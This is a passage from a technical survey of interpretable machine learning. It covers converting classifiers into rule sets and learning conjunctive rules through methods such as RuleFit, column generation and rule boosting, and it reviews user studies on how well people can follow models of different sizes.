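Numerical features, such as the size of a growth in a medical image, have no finite list of combinations to convert into rules. In the patent application *System and method for feature identification in digital images*, Fung, Sandilya and Rao (2005) describe how to approximate the classifier with rules that give each feature a range. They start from a linear support vector machine, a linear classifier trained to leave a wide margin between the two classes. In their view, telling a doctor that a weighted sum fell below a threshold explains nothing, while people are comfortable with ranges.

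With two features, we can draw the classifier as a straight line, with one class on each side. A rule that gives each feature a range is a rectangle. With more features, the line becomes a plane and the rectangle becomes a box. The method fills one side of the plane with boxes that don't overlap:

1. It rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 and reverses some of them, so that all the weights are positive and the class to be described lies on the side of the plane nearest zero.
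2. It fits a box that has one corner at zero and the opposite corner on the plane. This can be the box with the largest volume or the one that contains the most training examples. Finding the second is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.
3. It divides the rest of the space into as many regions as there are features. In the first region, feature 1 is above the box's limit. In the second, feature 1 is within its limit and feature 2 is above, and so on. The method then fits a new box in each region that still contains training examples of the class.

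The boxes leave part of the class uncovered. Suppose the class consists of all points whose two features add up to less than 1, which form a triangle. The largest rectangle in it allows each feature to go up to 0.5 and covers half of the triangle. Two smaller triangles remain, and the largest rectangle in each covers half of it. Three rectangles therefore cover 75% of the class, seven cover 87.5%, and it takes 127 to cover 99%. However many we add, a jagged strip along the line remains uncovered, so Fung and colleagues describe the rules as only asymptotically equivalent to the classifier.

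With more features, the first box covers much less. If the plane cuts off a corner of the space and crosses every axis between 0 and 1, the largest box covers n!/nⁿ of that corner for n features. This is 22% for three features, 4% for five and 0.04% for ten.

These are shares of volume, and real cases tend to cluster, so a box chosen to contain many examples may cover a much larger share of the cases. But a new case can fall into a region that had no training examples and match no rule, even though the classifier puts it in the class. The rules also get longer, because a box may need a limit on every feature with a non-zero weight. An L1 penalty in the support vector machine helps keep the number of these features down.

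Fung and colleagues suggest explaining a single decision with a rule that covers a box centred on the new case, with one corner at the nearest point of the plane. The whole box lies on the same side of the plane as the case, so the rule agrees with the classifier wherever it applies.

### Exact rules from small units

Exact conversion remains feasible if each weighted sum has only a few inputs or if the rules can't exceed a fixed length. According to *NN2Rules*, Tsukimoto limited the length of the rules in a 2000 method that turns each unit of a neural network into logical rules. With this limit, the method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

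*NN2Rules* itself sets no such limit, which is how it gets complete rule lists with perfect fidelity. It handles units that output zero if their weighted sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. Since these units aren't just on or off, the method works layer by layer, writing rules that divide the cases into groups within which each unit's output is a weighted sum of the original features. At the last layer, it must determine when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, as with the message filter.

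The rule lists were long even though the experiments used networks with only nine hidden units and data with six to nine features. They contained 182 rules for judging cars, 280 for nursery admissions, 2,064 for contraceptive use and 12,802 for income. The income list is about seven times as long as a list of every distinct positive case in the training data. The lists are long partly because the method makes every rule mention the features in a fixed order, which speeds up combining rules but splits some of them into several narrower ones.

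Most of the income rules never apply to the training data. Keeping only those that do reduces the list to 553 rules, which agree with the network on 99.2% of test cases. The same step works less well for the car rules, removing only 19 and lowering fidelity to 94.5%. On the few test cases that the network gets wrong, the shortened car list agrees with it only 54% of the time, so the list would be a poor guide to the network's errors.

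*TT-Sparse* (Soegeng, Modi and Peyrin, 2026) limits the inputs from the start of training. The model first converts numerical features into yes/no conditions, such as "cholesterol below 225". Each node in a layer then adds up a few weighted yes/no features and switches on if the total is positive. A final weighted sum combines the nodes' outputs with the original features.

Each node has to choose its k inputs, and such an all-or-nothing choice is awkward for neural network training, which works by small adjustments. In TT-Sparse, every feature therefore has a score sᵢ for each node. The node uses only the k features with the highest scores, but when training adjusts the scores, it treats feature i as if the node had selected it to the degree

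πᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−(sᵢ/τ + c)))

Here τ controls how sharp the selection is, and the program picks c so that the degrees add up to k. So the score of a feature just outside the top k can rise enough for it to replace another one.

To convert a trained node into rules, a program first lists the node's output for every combination of inputs in a truth table. With six inputs, the table has only 64 rows. The program then applies the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, which merges rows that differ in a single condition. For example, if a message with a link and a prize is flagged whether or not the sender is known, the rows for known and unknown senders merge into "link AND prize". The rules left when no more rows can merge are called prime implicants, and the program removes the redundant ones.

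Soegeng and colleagues measured the average size of the resulting rule sets over 28 data sets. A literal counts each time it appears.

| Inputs per node | Most rules possible | Average rules | Average literals | Average literals after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 2.3 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 10.5 | 5.1 |
| 6 | 20 | 5.7 | 19.2 | 7.1 |

For the last column, if a combination of inputs never occurs in the training data, the algorithm may assign it whichever output makes the rules shorter. The simplified rules therefore match the node exactly on combinations in the training data, but may disagree with it on others. Without this step, the rules match the node on every combination, but the rules for a six-input node have nearly three times as many literals.

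The model still ends in a weighted sum, so it is closer to a scorecard in which some lines are rules than to a single rule set. One model for heart disease starts from −1.04 and adds 0.97 for chest pain during exercise and 1.13 for a flat segment in the heart trace. If only those two lines apply to a patient, the score is 1.06, which corresponds to a risk of 74%. Another line subtracts 1.03 if either of two conjunctions holds. One of these conjunctions requires a maximum heart rate of at least 177 and an "oldpeak" reading below 2.25. Converting the whole model into an OR of ANDs would require converting the final sum too, and with dozens of lines the number of rules could grow as it does for a majority vote.

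Soegeng and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The table compares TT-Sparse with TabM, a neural network for tabular data that nobody can read directly, on six of the 14 two-class data sets. Size is the number of literals in the model, including single features and the constant.

| Data set | TT-Sparse: size | TT-Sparse: AUC | TabM: AUC |
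|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 9 | 0.730 | 0.731 |
| Heart disease | 11 | 0.931 | 0.924 |
| Bank | 112 | 0.910 | 0.935 |
| Credit card default | 128 | 0.792 | 0.788 |
| Forest cover | 194 | 0.855 | 0.980 |
| Road safety | 236 | 0.776 | 0.885 |

The rule model does as well as the neural network on COMPAS and heart disease with about ten literals, but it is far behind on forest cover and road safety, even with around 200. Soegeng and colleagues treat a size of 50 as the limit of what people can understand, and their chosen models exceed it on 10 of the 14 data sets. Soegeng and both colleagues disclose that they work for a company that sells TT-Sparse, so independent tests would be useful.

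Soegeng and colleagues' comparisons support limiting the inputs during training rather than afterwards. On the heart data, a version trained with all connections under an L1 penalty and then pruned needed 155 literals to reach an AUC of 0.902, while TT-Sparse reached 0.931 with 11. The researchers suggest that a network without the limit spreads its information over all the available connections, so later pruning destroys much of what it has learned.

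The limit did not help on the crime-rate data set, which has the most features (127). TT-Sparse explained 36% of the variation there, compared with 65% for both TabM and RuleFit, an older method that takes its conjunctions from decision trees.

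## Learning conjunctions of features

The message filter adds 3 points for a link whoever the sender is, so it blocks a booking reminder from a known clinic. No choice of weights for the four atomic features can make a link count only when the sender is unknown, because a weighted sum gives every message with a link the same number of points for it. A new feature, the conjunction "link AND unknown sender", can. If this feature gets the 3 points instead of "link", the clinic's reminder scores only 2, for urgent wording, and gets through. The drawback is that the gift-card message from the colleague's address also gets through.

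Conjunctions also allow decisions that no weighted sum of atomic features can make. Suppose a filter should flag only messages with both a link and an unknown sender, or both a prize and urgent wording. With atomic features, the weights of "link" and "unknown sender" must together reach the threshold, and so must those of "prize" and "urgent wording". All four weights then add up to at least twice the threshold. But the filter should let through a message with only a link and a prize, and one with only an unknown sender and urgent wording. The weights of each of these pairs must add up to less than the threshold, so all four must add up to less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. With the two conjunctions as features, a weight of 1 for each and a threshold of 1 are enough.

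### Too many candidates to list

A hundred yes/no features give 200 literals, 19,800 conjunctions of two literals and 1,293,600 of three, for 1,313,600 candidates in all. A computer can still check these one by one. With 100,000 features, there are about 20 billion conjunctions of two literals alone. With no limit on length, M conditions give 2ᴹ − 1 conjunctions even without negations, as Zhang, Ren and Li (2026) point out in *Logic-Logit*. For 100 conditions, this is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The number grows further if each numerical feature has many possible thresholds, or if a language model writes new conditions.

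A large number of candidates also makes lucky matches more likely. Suppose half of all messages are unwanted, and a conjunction unrelated to whether a message is unwanted matches ten messages. The chance that all ten are unwanted is 1 in 1,024. Among 1,313,600 such conjunctions, we would expect nearly 1,300 to match only unwanted messages. A thorough search therefore needs a penalty on rules, or a check on examples held back from training.

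### Taking rules from decision trees

RuleFit, which Friedman and Popescu published in 2008, considers only conjunctions that appear in decision trees. It works in four steps:

1. It trains many small trees, each a little different from the others.
2. It turns every path from the top of a tree to a lower node into a conjunction. If a tree first tests for a link and then for an unknown sender, one of its paths gives "link AND unknown sender".
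3. It makes each conjunction a new yes/no feature and adds it to the original features.
4. It fits a linear model with an L1 penalty, which sets the weights of most rules to zero.

A tree with three levels of yes/no tests has at most 14 nodes below the top, so 500 such trees supply at most 7,000 candidates. This makes the last step easy, but the model can contain only conjunctions that the trees happened to produce. Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues argue in *Sparse Oblique Rule Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2026) that these conjunctions are often poorly suited to a small model. One reason is that every path in a tree begins with a test of the same feature, so a rule may include a condition it doesn't need.

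Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026), in *SR4-Fit*, changed the fourth step. Their method gives each rule two weights, β for making predictions and w for deciding whether the rule stays, and minimises

logistic loss of β + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ| + (κ/2) Σⱼ (βⱼ − wⱼ)²

The last term keeps the two weights, β and w, close together. The program alternates between adjusting β to fit the data and setting w by soft-thresholding β. A rule stays only if its β ends up larger than λ/κ in absolute value.

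In tests on elections to the US House of Representatives, using four sets of features, SR4-Fit predicted the winning party with 99.8% to 99.9% accuracy. RuleFit reached 99.4% to 99.7%, and a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees by vote, reached 99.2% to 99.5%.

This is a weak test of conjunctions, because two features nearly determine the outcome. All four sets include a Democratic and a Republican percentage, which Murali Krishnan and Hougen describe as shares of registered voters. But many US states don't register voters by party, and one of the rules requires more than 48.7% Democrats and almost 50% Republicans, which leaves less than 1.3% for everyone else. The percentages look more like vote shares, which would nearly determine the winner.

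Results on ordinary public data were less striking. SR4-Fit scored 96.5% on breast tumours, slightly ahead of RuleFit, but its 95.7% on vehicle outlines was behind a support vector machine's 97.4%. Murali Krishnan and Hougen don't state the number of features or rules. They combine accuracy, stability, number of rules and rule length into a single interpretability score, which doesn't show how much a person would have to read.

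### Searching for rules that improve the fit

Column generation alternates between fitting a model to the rules found so far and searching for another rule that would improve it, instead of fixing the list of candidates in advance. Dash, Günlük and Wei used it for unweighted rule sets in 2018, and Wei and colleagues for weighted rules in 2019. The name comes from picturing the data as a table with one row per case and one column per possible rule. The program writes out only a few of these columns.

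Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, give the formula for a version with unweighted rules. For the message filter, it would minimise the number of unwanted messages that no rule covers, plus the number of rules that cover each legitimate message, with a limit on the total length of the rules. A legitimate message that matches three rules counts three times, although the filter makes only one mistake on it. This overcounting keeps the formula linear and so easier to solve. The search goes as follows:

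1. The program solves the problem for the current rules, and may select a rule by a fraction, such as 0.3.
2. The solution gives every unwanted message a price, which measures how much the total would fall if that message no longer needed a rule. A message that no rule covers has a price of 1, and one with more cover than it needs has a price of 0. If the limit on length matters, each extra literal has a price too.
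3. The program looks for a conjunction that covers unwanted messages whose prices add up to more than the number of legitimate messages it covers plus the price of its literals.
4. It adds this rule and starts again. When there is no such rule left, it solves the problem once more for the rules it has found, this time without fractions.

Suppose the rule "link AND urgent wording" covers 30 unwanted messages with a weight of 1, 10 unwanted messages with a weight of 0, and 4 legitimate messages. Each legitimate message subtracts 1 from the gain, and each of the rule's two literals subtracts 3. The gain is 30 − 4 − 6 = 20, so the algorithm adds the rule.

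If the program proves in step 3 that no improving rule exists, its fractional solution is optimal over all allowed conjunctions, including those it never generated, so no rule set can have a lower total. The final rule set may still have a higher total than the fractional solution, because the fractional search does not always find the rules that make up the best set.

For weighted rules, Zhang and colleagues describe the same alternation, with step 1 updating the weights of the current rules. With an L1 penalty, a new rule gets a non-zero weight only if its usefulness g exceeds λ, as for any other feature. With the logistic loss, we compute g by subtracting the predicted probability from the true label (1 or 0) for each case the rule covers, adding up the differences, and taking the absolute value of the sum. If a rule covers 20 unwanted messages to which the current model gives a probability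 of 0.3, g is 20 × 0.7 = 14.

The search in step 3 is the hard part. If rules can have at most two literals and there are 100 features, the program can try all 20,000 candidates. For long rules over many features, the search is itself a difficult optimisation problem. Vidal and Ferry report that Röber and colleagues (2025) proved the exact search NP-hard for their version with weighted rules, and used a quickly grown decision tree to suggest new rules instead. This allows the method to handle large data sets, but it gives up the guarantee, because an improving rule may exist even if the tree finds none.

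### Discarding whole branches

An exact search can often skip most candidates. It starts with single literals and adds one at a time, so the candidates form a tree in which each longer conjunction extends a shorter one. Adding a literal can remove cases from a conjunction's coverage but never add any, so the search can bound the usefulness of a whole branch without examining it.

Suppose λ is 5, and the gaps of the messages that "link AND prize" covers add up to 4.2 for the unwanted ones and −3.1 for the legitimate ones. Any longer conjunction that starts with these two literals covers a subset of the same messages, so its gaps add up to between −3.1 and 4.2. Therefore g can't exceed 4.2, which is less than λ, and none of these conjunctions gets a nonzero weight. With 100 features, this calculation rules out about 5.7 × 10⁴⁶ of them.

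That bound holds only for the current model's gaps, so the program has to search again after every update. Safe pattern pruning uses a stricter bound that also holds for the final weights. If a branch fails this stricter test, no conjunction in it can appear in the optimal model, so the program can drop the whole branch before fitting the model.

These bounds work well when conditions are rarely met. If a word occurs in only 12 messages, the sums are usually small, and the program can discard most of the word's branch at once. Negations are harder, because "the message doesn't contain this word" may be true of nearly every message. The sums for unwanted and legitimate messages are then both large, and the program has to search deeper before it can discard anything.

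A simpler kind of pattern mining sets a minimum coverage and discards every branch that falls below it. Behzadimanesh and colleagues point out that if the useful rules cover few cases, the minimum has to be low, which makes the pool of candidates very large.

### Adding one rule at a time

Boosting skips the exact search. As Behzadimanesh and colleagues describe it, the program starts with a constant that gives every case the same prediction. It then computes the gaps and looks for a rule with a large g. To build the rule, it tries every single condition and keeps the best, then tries adding each possible second condition, and so on. It adds the finished rule to the model, refits the weights of all the rules, and repeats the process until it has as many rules as the user wants.

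Refitting all the weights whenever a rule is added keeps the model short, because the weights of earlier rules can adjust to the new one. Programs such as XGBoost, which are designed for very large models, compute each weight only once to save time.

Building a rule one condition at a time can miss conditions that are useful only together, as can the beam search in FasterRisk. Suppose links and unknown senders are each equally common in unwanted and legitimate messages, but occur together mostly in unwanted ones. Neither condition looks useful alone, so the program may never start the rule that needs both.

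Even so, Behzadimanesh and colleagues report that boosting rules directly usually gives a better balance of accuracy and size than selecting them from trees. Their own work changes the conditions. An ordinary condition tests one feature, so it takes a staircase of rules to follow a boundary that slants across two features. In *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025) let each condition be a sparse weighted sum. For example, one rule for detecting forged banknotes from two measurements of an image requires

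2.81 × variance + 1.5 × skewness ≥ −0.28

To find such a sum, the program uses logistic regression with an L1 penalty to predict whether each case's gap is positive or negative, counting cases with large gaps more heavily. It adjusts the penalty strength λ until the required number of features remains, then refits their weights without the penalty. If the features are logarithms, a sum can also represent a ratio. For example, one condition in a model of diabetes stands in for body mass index, which the program had to work out from height and weight.

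A model of Californian house prices shows both the gain and the cost. To halve the error of a constant prediction, ordinary boosting needed five rules with 14 conditions. With sums, two rules with three conditions were enough. One of them is

0.52 × income + 0.01 × house age + 0.27 × bedrooms − latitude − 0.98 × longitude ≥ 84.02

Because the weights of latitude and longitude are almost equal, this condition defines a line roughly parallel to the coast, and the rule raises the predicted price on the seaward side. A higher income in the district moves the line inland. Many "north of here AND west of there" conditions would be needed to describe such a line, but few people would recognise the line from the formula.

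The 2025 paper compared the method with ordinary rule boosting on ten data sets. The method's models were smaller at the same test error on all ten. For red wine quality, for instance, the size was 9 instead of 43. A model's size is the number of rules, plus the number of conditions, plus the number of features in each condition, so "link AND prize" has a size of 5. The 2026 paper used 14 data sets and added a version of RuleFit that takes weighted sums from its trees. The table shows the size at which each method halved the loss of a constant prediction. It includes only the real data sets on which at least one method did this with a size of at most 100.

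| Data set | Boosting, ordinary conditions | RuleFit with sums | Boosting with sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 24 | 27 | 12 |
| Breast tumours | 7 | 13 | 6 |
| Banknotes | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Car prices | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Voices | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| House prices | 38 | 35 | 20 |

Boosting with sums gave the smallest model on 7 of the 14 data sets when the target was to cut the loss by a quarter, on 5 when the target was to halve it, and on 6 when the target was to cut it by three quarters. This is a narrower lead than in the earlier paper. Some of the gain seems to come from the sums rather than from boosting. For red wine, cutting the loss by a quarter took a model of size 38 with ordinary boosting, 13 with RuleFit and sums, and 12 with boosting and sums.

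On five of the 14 data sets, including the one on income, no method halved the loss at any size up to 100. The largest number of features in either paper was 30.

Behzadimanesh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers how much there is to store but not the effort of mental arithmetic. A person can check three thresholds at a glance, but adding 0.52 times one number and 0.98 times another takes a calculator. They suggest restricting the weights to small whole numbers, as in a scorecard.

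### Why a rule's weight can't be read alone

Methods that produce weighted rules usually let the rules overlap, so that several apply to the same case. Suppose a model contains these two:

- If link, add 5 points.
- If link AND known sender, subtract 3 points.

Every message that matches the second rule also matches the first, so a link from a known sender raises the score by 2. The negative weight only corrects the first rule, which adds too many points for these messages. A reader who looks only at the second rule will wrongly conclude that a link from a known sender lowers the score.

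The same model can also be written with 5 points for "link AND unknown sender" and 2 points for "link AND known sender". Every message gets the same score as before, but now both weights are positive, and each one gives the full effect of a link for that kind of sender. An L1 penalty favours this second version, because its weights add up to 7, while those of the first add up to 8, ignoring signs. Boosting may well find the broad rule first and then add the correction, which gives the first version.

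Rules that never overlap, such as those from a decision tree, avoid this problem, but the rule set can be much longer. Ten overlapping rules with one literal each can give 1,024 different scores, one for every combination of the literals' truth values. Giving the same scores without overlap would take 1,024 rules with ten literals each.

The election models may contain an example. In most trials, SR4-Fit gave the rule "at most 48.7% Democrats AND more than 45.5% Republicans" a positive weight, which favors the Republicans. In several trials, the weight was negative. Murali Krishnan and Hougen read this as a sign that the rule had picked out districts that elect Democrats, and noted that people in these districts were older, whiter and better educated than average. A simpler explanation is that other rules in those models already pushed the same districts too far towards the Republicans, and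 the negative weight corrected for this. To find out which explanation is right, one would have to add up the weights of all the rules that apply to each district.

### Rule sets and lists without weights

In an unweighted rule set, a reader can judge each rule without looking at the others, but no rule can make an exception to another. If "link AND prize" is right except for messages from colleagues, the exception has to go into that rule as a third literal.

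Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, optimise all the rules of a set together. They fix the number of rules in advance, say 20, and give each rule a yes/no variable for every literal, which is 1 if the rule includes that literal. An integer program then minimises

training errors + α × √(n/m) × (number of literals in all rules)

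for n examples and m features. The program also needs variables that record whether each rule covers each example. Pammer and colleagues found that they could leave these out for negative examples, and that for positive ones it is enough to check the features that are 0, since only those can make a rule fail.

On each of nine public data sets with between 17 and 116 yes/no features, the method matched or beat the accuracy of the four others it was compared with. On average it classified 99.0% of test cases correctly, against 97.5% for the next best method. But several of these data sets are puzzles whose labels follow an exact logical rule, which suits a method that searches for one. On the voting records of 435 members of Congress, the method's lead over the next best was 0.9 percentage points, or about four members.

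One of the puzzles, monk-2, also shows that an accurate rule set can be hard to read. A case is positive if exactly two of six attributes have their first value. RIPPER, a greedy rule learner from 1995, reached 73.5% accuracy, and the integer program reached 100%. But changing any one of the six conditions in a positive case makes it negative, so every correct rule has to mention all six attributes. There are 15 ways to choose two attributes out of six, so a perfect rule set has at least 15 rules with six literals each. As with the majority vote, stating the count, "exactly two of the six", is much shorter.

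Pammer and colleagues don't report how long their rules are, and the penalty on length is weak. With their setting of α = 0.06, a literal in the largest experiment outweighs its penalty if it prevents one or two errors among about 44,000 training cases. In the SLIM example, a feature had to prevent ten errors in 1,000.

That experiment predicts people's income from 130 yes/no features. After five minutes, the program's accuracy was 76.1%, the same as putting everyone in the lower income band. After two hours, it was 80.3%. When the program started from RIPPER's rules instead, it reached 85.2% in two hours, about a percentage point better than RIPPER alone. Removing from each rule's options 70% of the literals that RIPPER had not used raised this to 85.5%. One reason this helps is that the same set of 20 rules can be written in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, many of which the solver may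 have to deal with separately. Pammer and colleagues still name scale as the method's main limitation.

Another exact method, MLIC (2018), instead uses a MaxSAT solver, which looks for true/false values that satisfy every compulsory logical statement and as many optional ones as possible. The compulsory statements define when a rule covers a case. The optional ones include, for each case, that the rules classify it correctly and, for each literal, that the rules don't use it, so the solver balances errors against the length of the rules.

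Boolean compressed sensing, from 2013, borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory mixes many people's blood samples and the mixture tests positive if anyone in it is infected. Similarly, when the rule is an OR of a few features, each case is a mixture of its active features, and its label is positive if at least one of them belongs to the rule. Finding the rule is then like finding the few infected people, which a linear program that allows fractional values can often do. Swapping the classes and negating the features turns the OR into an AND.

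For rule lists, Vidal and Ferry cite CORELS (2018), which finds the best order for a given collection of rules. It can handle hundreds of thousands of examples, but only when there are few features.

### Rules first, then a weighted sum

A model can also use rules for the easy cases and a weighted sum for the rest. *Learning Rules-First Classifiers* (Cohen, Daniely and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a model to prevent embarrassing mistakes, meaning errors on cases that a person could settle with a simple reason. Any one of k special features guarantees the positive class, and if none is present, a linear classifier decides. A reader can understand each rule alone, because it overrides everything else. Each rule is a single feature, so the method doesn't search for conjunctions.

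Cohen and colleagues asked how many training examples it takes to learn such a model. The number depends on k and on B, a limit on the size of the weights in the linear part. A larger B allows finer distinctions. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it shows only how the requirements grow. Each requirement is also inversely proportional to the error rate one is willing to accept.

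| Method | Fast? | Examples needed | For k = 20 and B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model of this kind | No | k + B² | 120 |
| Greedy selection of rules | Yes | kB + B² | 300 |
| Penalty on the size of the weights | Yes | at least kB² | 2,000 |

The greedy method looks for a feature that appears only in positive training examples and covers enough of them. It makes that feature a rule, removes the examples the rule covers, and looks for the next one. When no feature qualifies, it fits a linear classifier to the remaining examples. Boosting then combines several such classifiers to reach the accuracy in the table. The set covering machine uses a similar greedy step to build a short conjunction, and it works on genome data with millions of features.

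A penalty on the size of the weights does worse because each rule needs a weight large enough to override the whole linear part. In Cohen and colleagues' example, each of the k rules needs a weight of at least B, so the squares of these weights sum to at least kB², and the number of examples needed grows with that sum. An L1 penalty is therefore a poor way to find features that should decide a case outright, though it works well for picking a few useful features.

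The gap between the first two rows is more surprising. In principle, the model can be learned from fewer examples than the greedy method needs, but no known fast method can do this. Cohen and colleagues show that a substantially better fast method could also learn linear classifiers from partly mislabelled data, a much-studied problem, in cases too hard for any known algorithm. They present this as evidence that the greedy method is close to the best possible, but it is not a proof.

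In their largest test, Cohen and colleagues classified tweets as positive or negative using about 6,500 word stems, with 3,000 tweets for training. No word is a perfect guide to sentiment, so they accepted stems as rules if they were right often enough, such as "disappoint", "terribl" and "thank". The rules corrected some mistakes made by an ordinary linear classifier, which had labelled a tweet about Boko Haram claiming responsibility for attacks as positive. The rule for the stem "attack" changed the label to negative. Accuracy rose as they added more rules, then fell once they added unreliable ones. They also tried pairs of words as features, to deal with negation in phrases such as "not good", but this didn't make the rules-first classifier more accurate.

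## How much of a model people can follow

The methods above shorten a model by reducing the number of weights, rules or literals, on the assumption that people find shorter models easier to read. Several research groups have tested this by giving people models of different sizes and kinds and asking them to work out a model's output, check a decision or correct a mistake.

### Apartment prices with two features or eight

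Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. The participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear model. One version of the model used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version added bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, the maintenance fee and the distances to the subway and a school. Some people saw the model's weights, and others saw only its prediction. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost all of them, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

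The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 250 for each of the four presentations and 250 who had no model. After ten practice apartments, they went through twelve new ones. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction and then estimated the price themselves.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, and people who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw no weights. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned to compare eight weights with none, but they got the same result in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to the US median. Eight weights would count as very sparse in most of the comparisons above. The number of weights may not be the only problem, because the model also gave total rooms a negative weight to make up for their correlation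 with bedrooms, and the researchers suspect that this confused people.

Seeing the weights did not help people use the model either. On ordinary apartments, the model's predictions were better than people's own estimates, so people would have done best to copy them. But those who saw two weights strayed from the predictions about as far as those whose model had eight hidden weights. People still made better estimates with any version of the model than without one.

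The last two apartments tested whether people could correct a model's mistake. One had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the two-feature model priced it at $1,516,000 because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this price less than people who didn't. The other apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, and the two-feature model priced it at $1,190,000. Here, seeing the weights had no clear effect on how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but people who saw them estimated the actual price less accurately. People without a model came closer to the actual price than either group.

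In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting it. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants got a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and seeing the weights then made no significant difference. Without the warning, people again did worse if they saw the weights.

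Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and made them overlook what was odd about the apartment. They also suspected that people stuck too closely to their own earlier guesses of the model's prediction, but that can't be the whole explanation, because nobody made such guesses in the fourth experiment.

The visible weights did help the researchers, who designed the odd apartments after noticing how much the model added to the price for an extra bathroom. They were looking for faults in the model, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments cast doubt on the benefit of visible weights for a doctor who uses a model on each new patient, as the participants did with apartments, but not for a doctor who checks the model for faults before a hospital adopts it.

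### Calculating a prediction by hand

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues compared decision trees, logistic regression and very small neural networks with three units per hidden layer. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. The models used two to five made-up inputs with names like "a" and "b", so participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

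Each person saw one model of each type. For the logistic regression and the network, they worked through the multiplications and additions by filling in blanks on a form. They then had to say what the model would predict if one input changed slightly. They could see their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Guessing would give the right answer to each question half the time.

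| Correct answers | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 77% | 64% | 60% |
| Changed input | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Trees were clearly the easiest to follow. People did significantly better with logistic regression than with the network only on the changed input, not the original, and on the changed input they did no better with the network than by guessing.

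The 64% for logistic regression is low for a model with at most five inputs. If everyone who couldn't work out the answer guessed, then only about 27% worked it out. The format partly explains this. People had to multiply numbers such as −218 by weights such as 0.2 and then convert the total into a probability. The conversion was unnecessary, because the probability exceeds 0.5 whenever the total exceeds zero. A scorecard with small whole numbers and a threshold avoids both difficulties, so people would probably do better with one.

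Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each prediction. In a tree, this number depends on the case. In one example, the same tree took 17 operations over five levels for one case and 32 operations over ten levels for another. People made more mistakes on cases that needed more operations, but this trend was clear only for trees. Some people spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network, and participants consistently failed with the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations. No tree or logistic regression in the study was that large, so the failures may be due to the number of operations or to something else about networks.

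### New concepts take longer than extra lines

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of added complexity in a rule set slows people most. They wrote the rule sets by hand, about either the food preferences of imaginary aliens or the medicines that suit them. In six experiments, people used the rules to work out a recommendation, check a given one, or decide if changing one observation would affect whether the recommendation was right.

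The rule sets had two to ten lines, and some also included definitions. One experiment varied the number of lines and the number of items in each outcome. Another varied how often each condition appeared. A third introduced concepts that combine several conditions. In the message filter, a rule set could define "suspicious" as "unknown sender OR urgent wording" and then include the rule "if link AND suspicious, flag", or it could spell the concept out inside the rule, as "if link AND (unknown sender OR urgent wording), flag".

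The table shows how many seconds each change added to a correct answer on average, according to the researchers' regressions.

| Change | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more item in each outcome | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more appearance of each condition | +1.9 | +0.9 |

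Going from two lines to ten therefore added 8 or 9 seconds, and going from one concept to five added about 24. Repeated conditions had no statistically significant effect. Concepts had a significant effect in both settings. The effects of lines and items were weaker. Judging by the p-values, they pass the researchers' strict threshold only for medicines, although the paper's text says they pass it only for recipes.

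Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to save time, since they break a long rule into simpler pieces. They suggest that the definitions may have made the rules harder to scan. Every question was also about a different alien, so people had little chance to get used to a concept. Doctors already know what "hypertension" means when they see it on a scorecard, so the result is more relevant to features a program has invented, whose definitions are new to every reader.

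None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, but less careful readers might make more mistakes with ten lines than with two. The instructions told people to put accuracy before speed, and the researchers analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. People made more mistakes when judging the effect of a changed observation than when working out a recommendation, and they took about 9 to 21 seconds longer.

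Rudin's limit of about seven items may therefore matter less for a rule set that people can look at while they use it. The limit comes from research on working memory. Lage and colleagues point out that one item can be complex. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until one splits them into CIA, FBI and NSA.

### Lists, sets and tables

The arrangement of the rules also matters. According to Lage and colleagues, a 2016 study by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec found that people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from an unordered rule set than from a rule list. The fifth rule in a list applies only when the first four don't, so a reader has to consider all five to describe the cases it decides.

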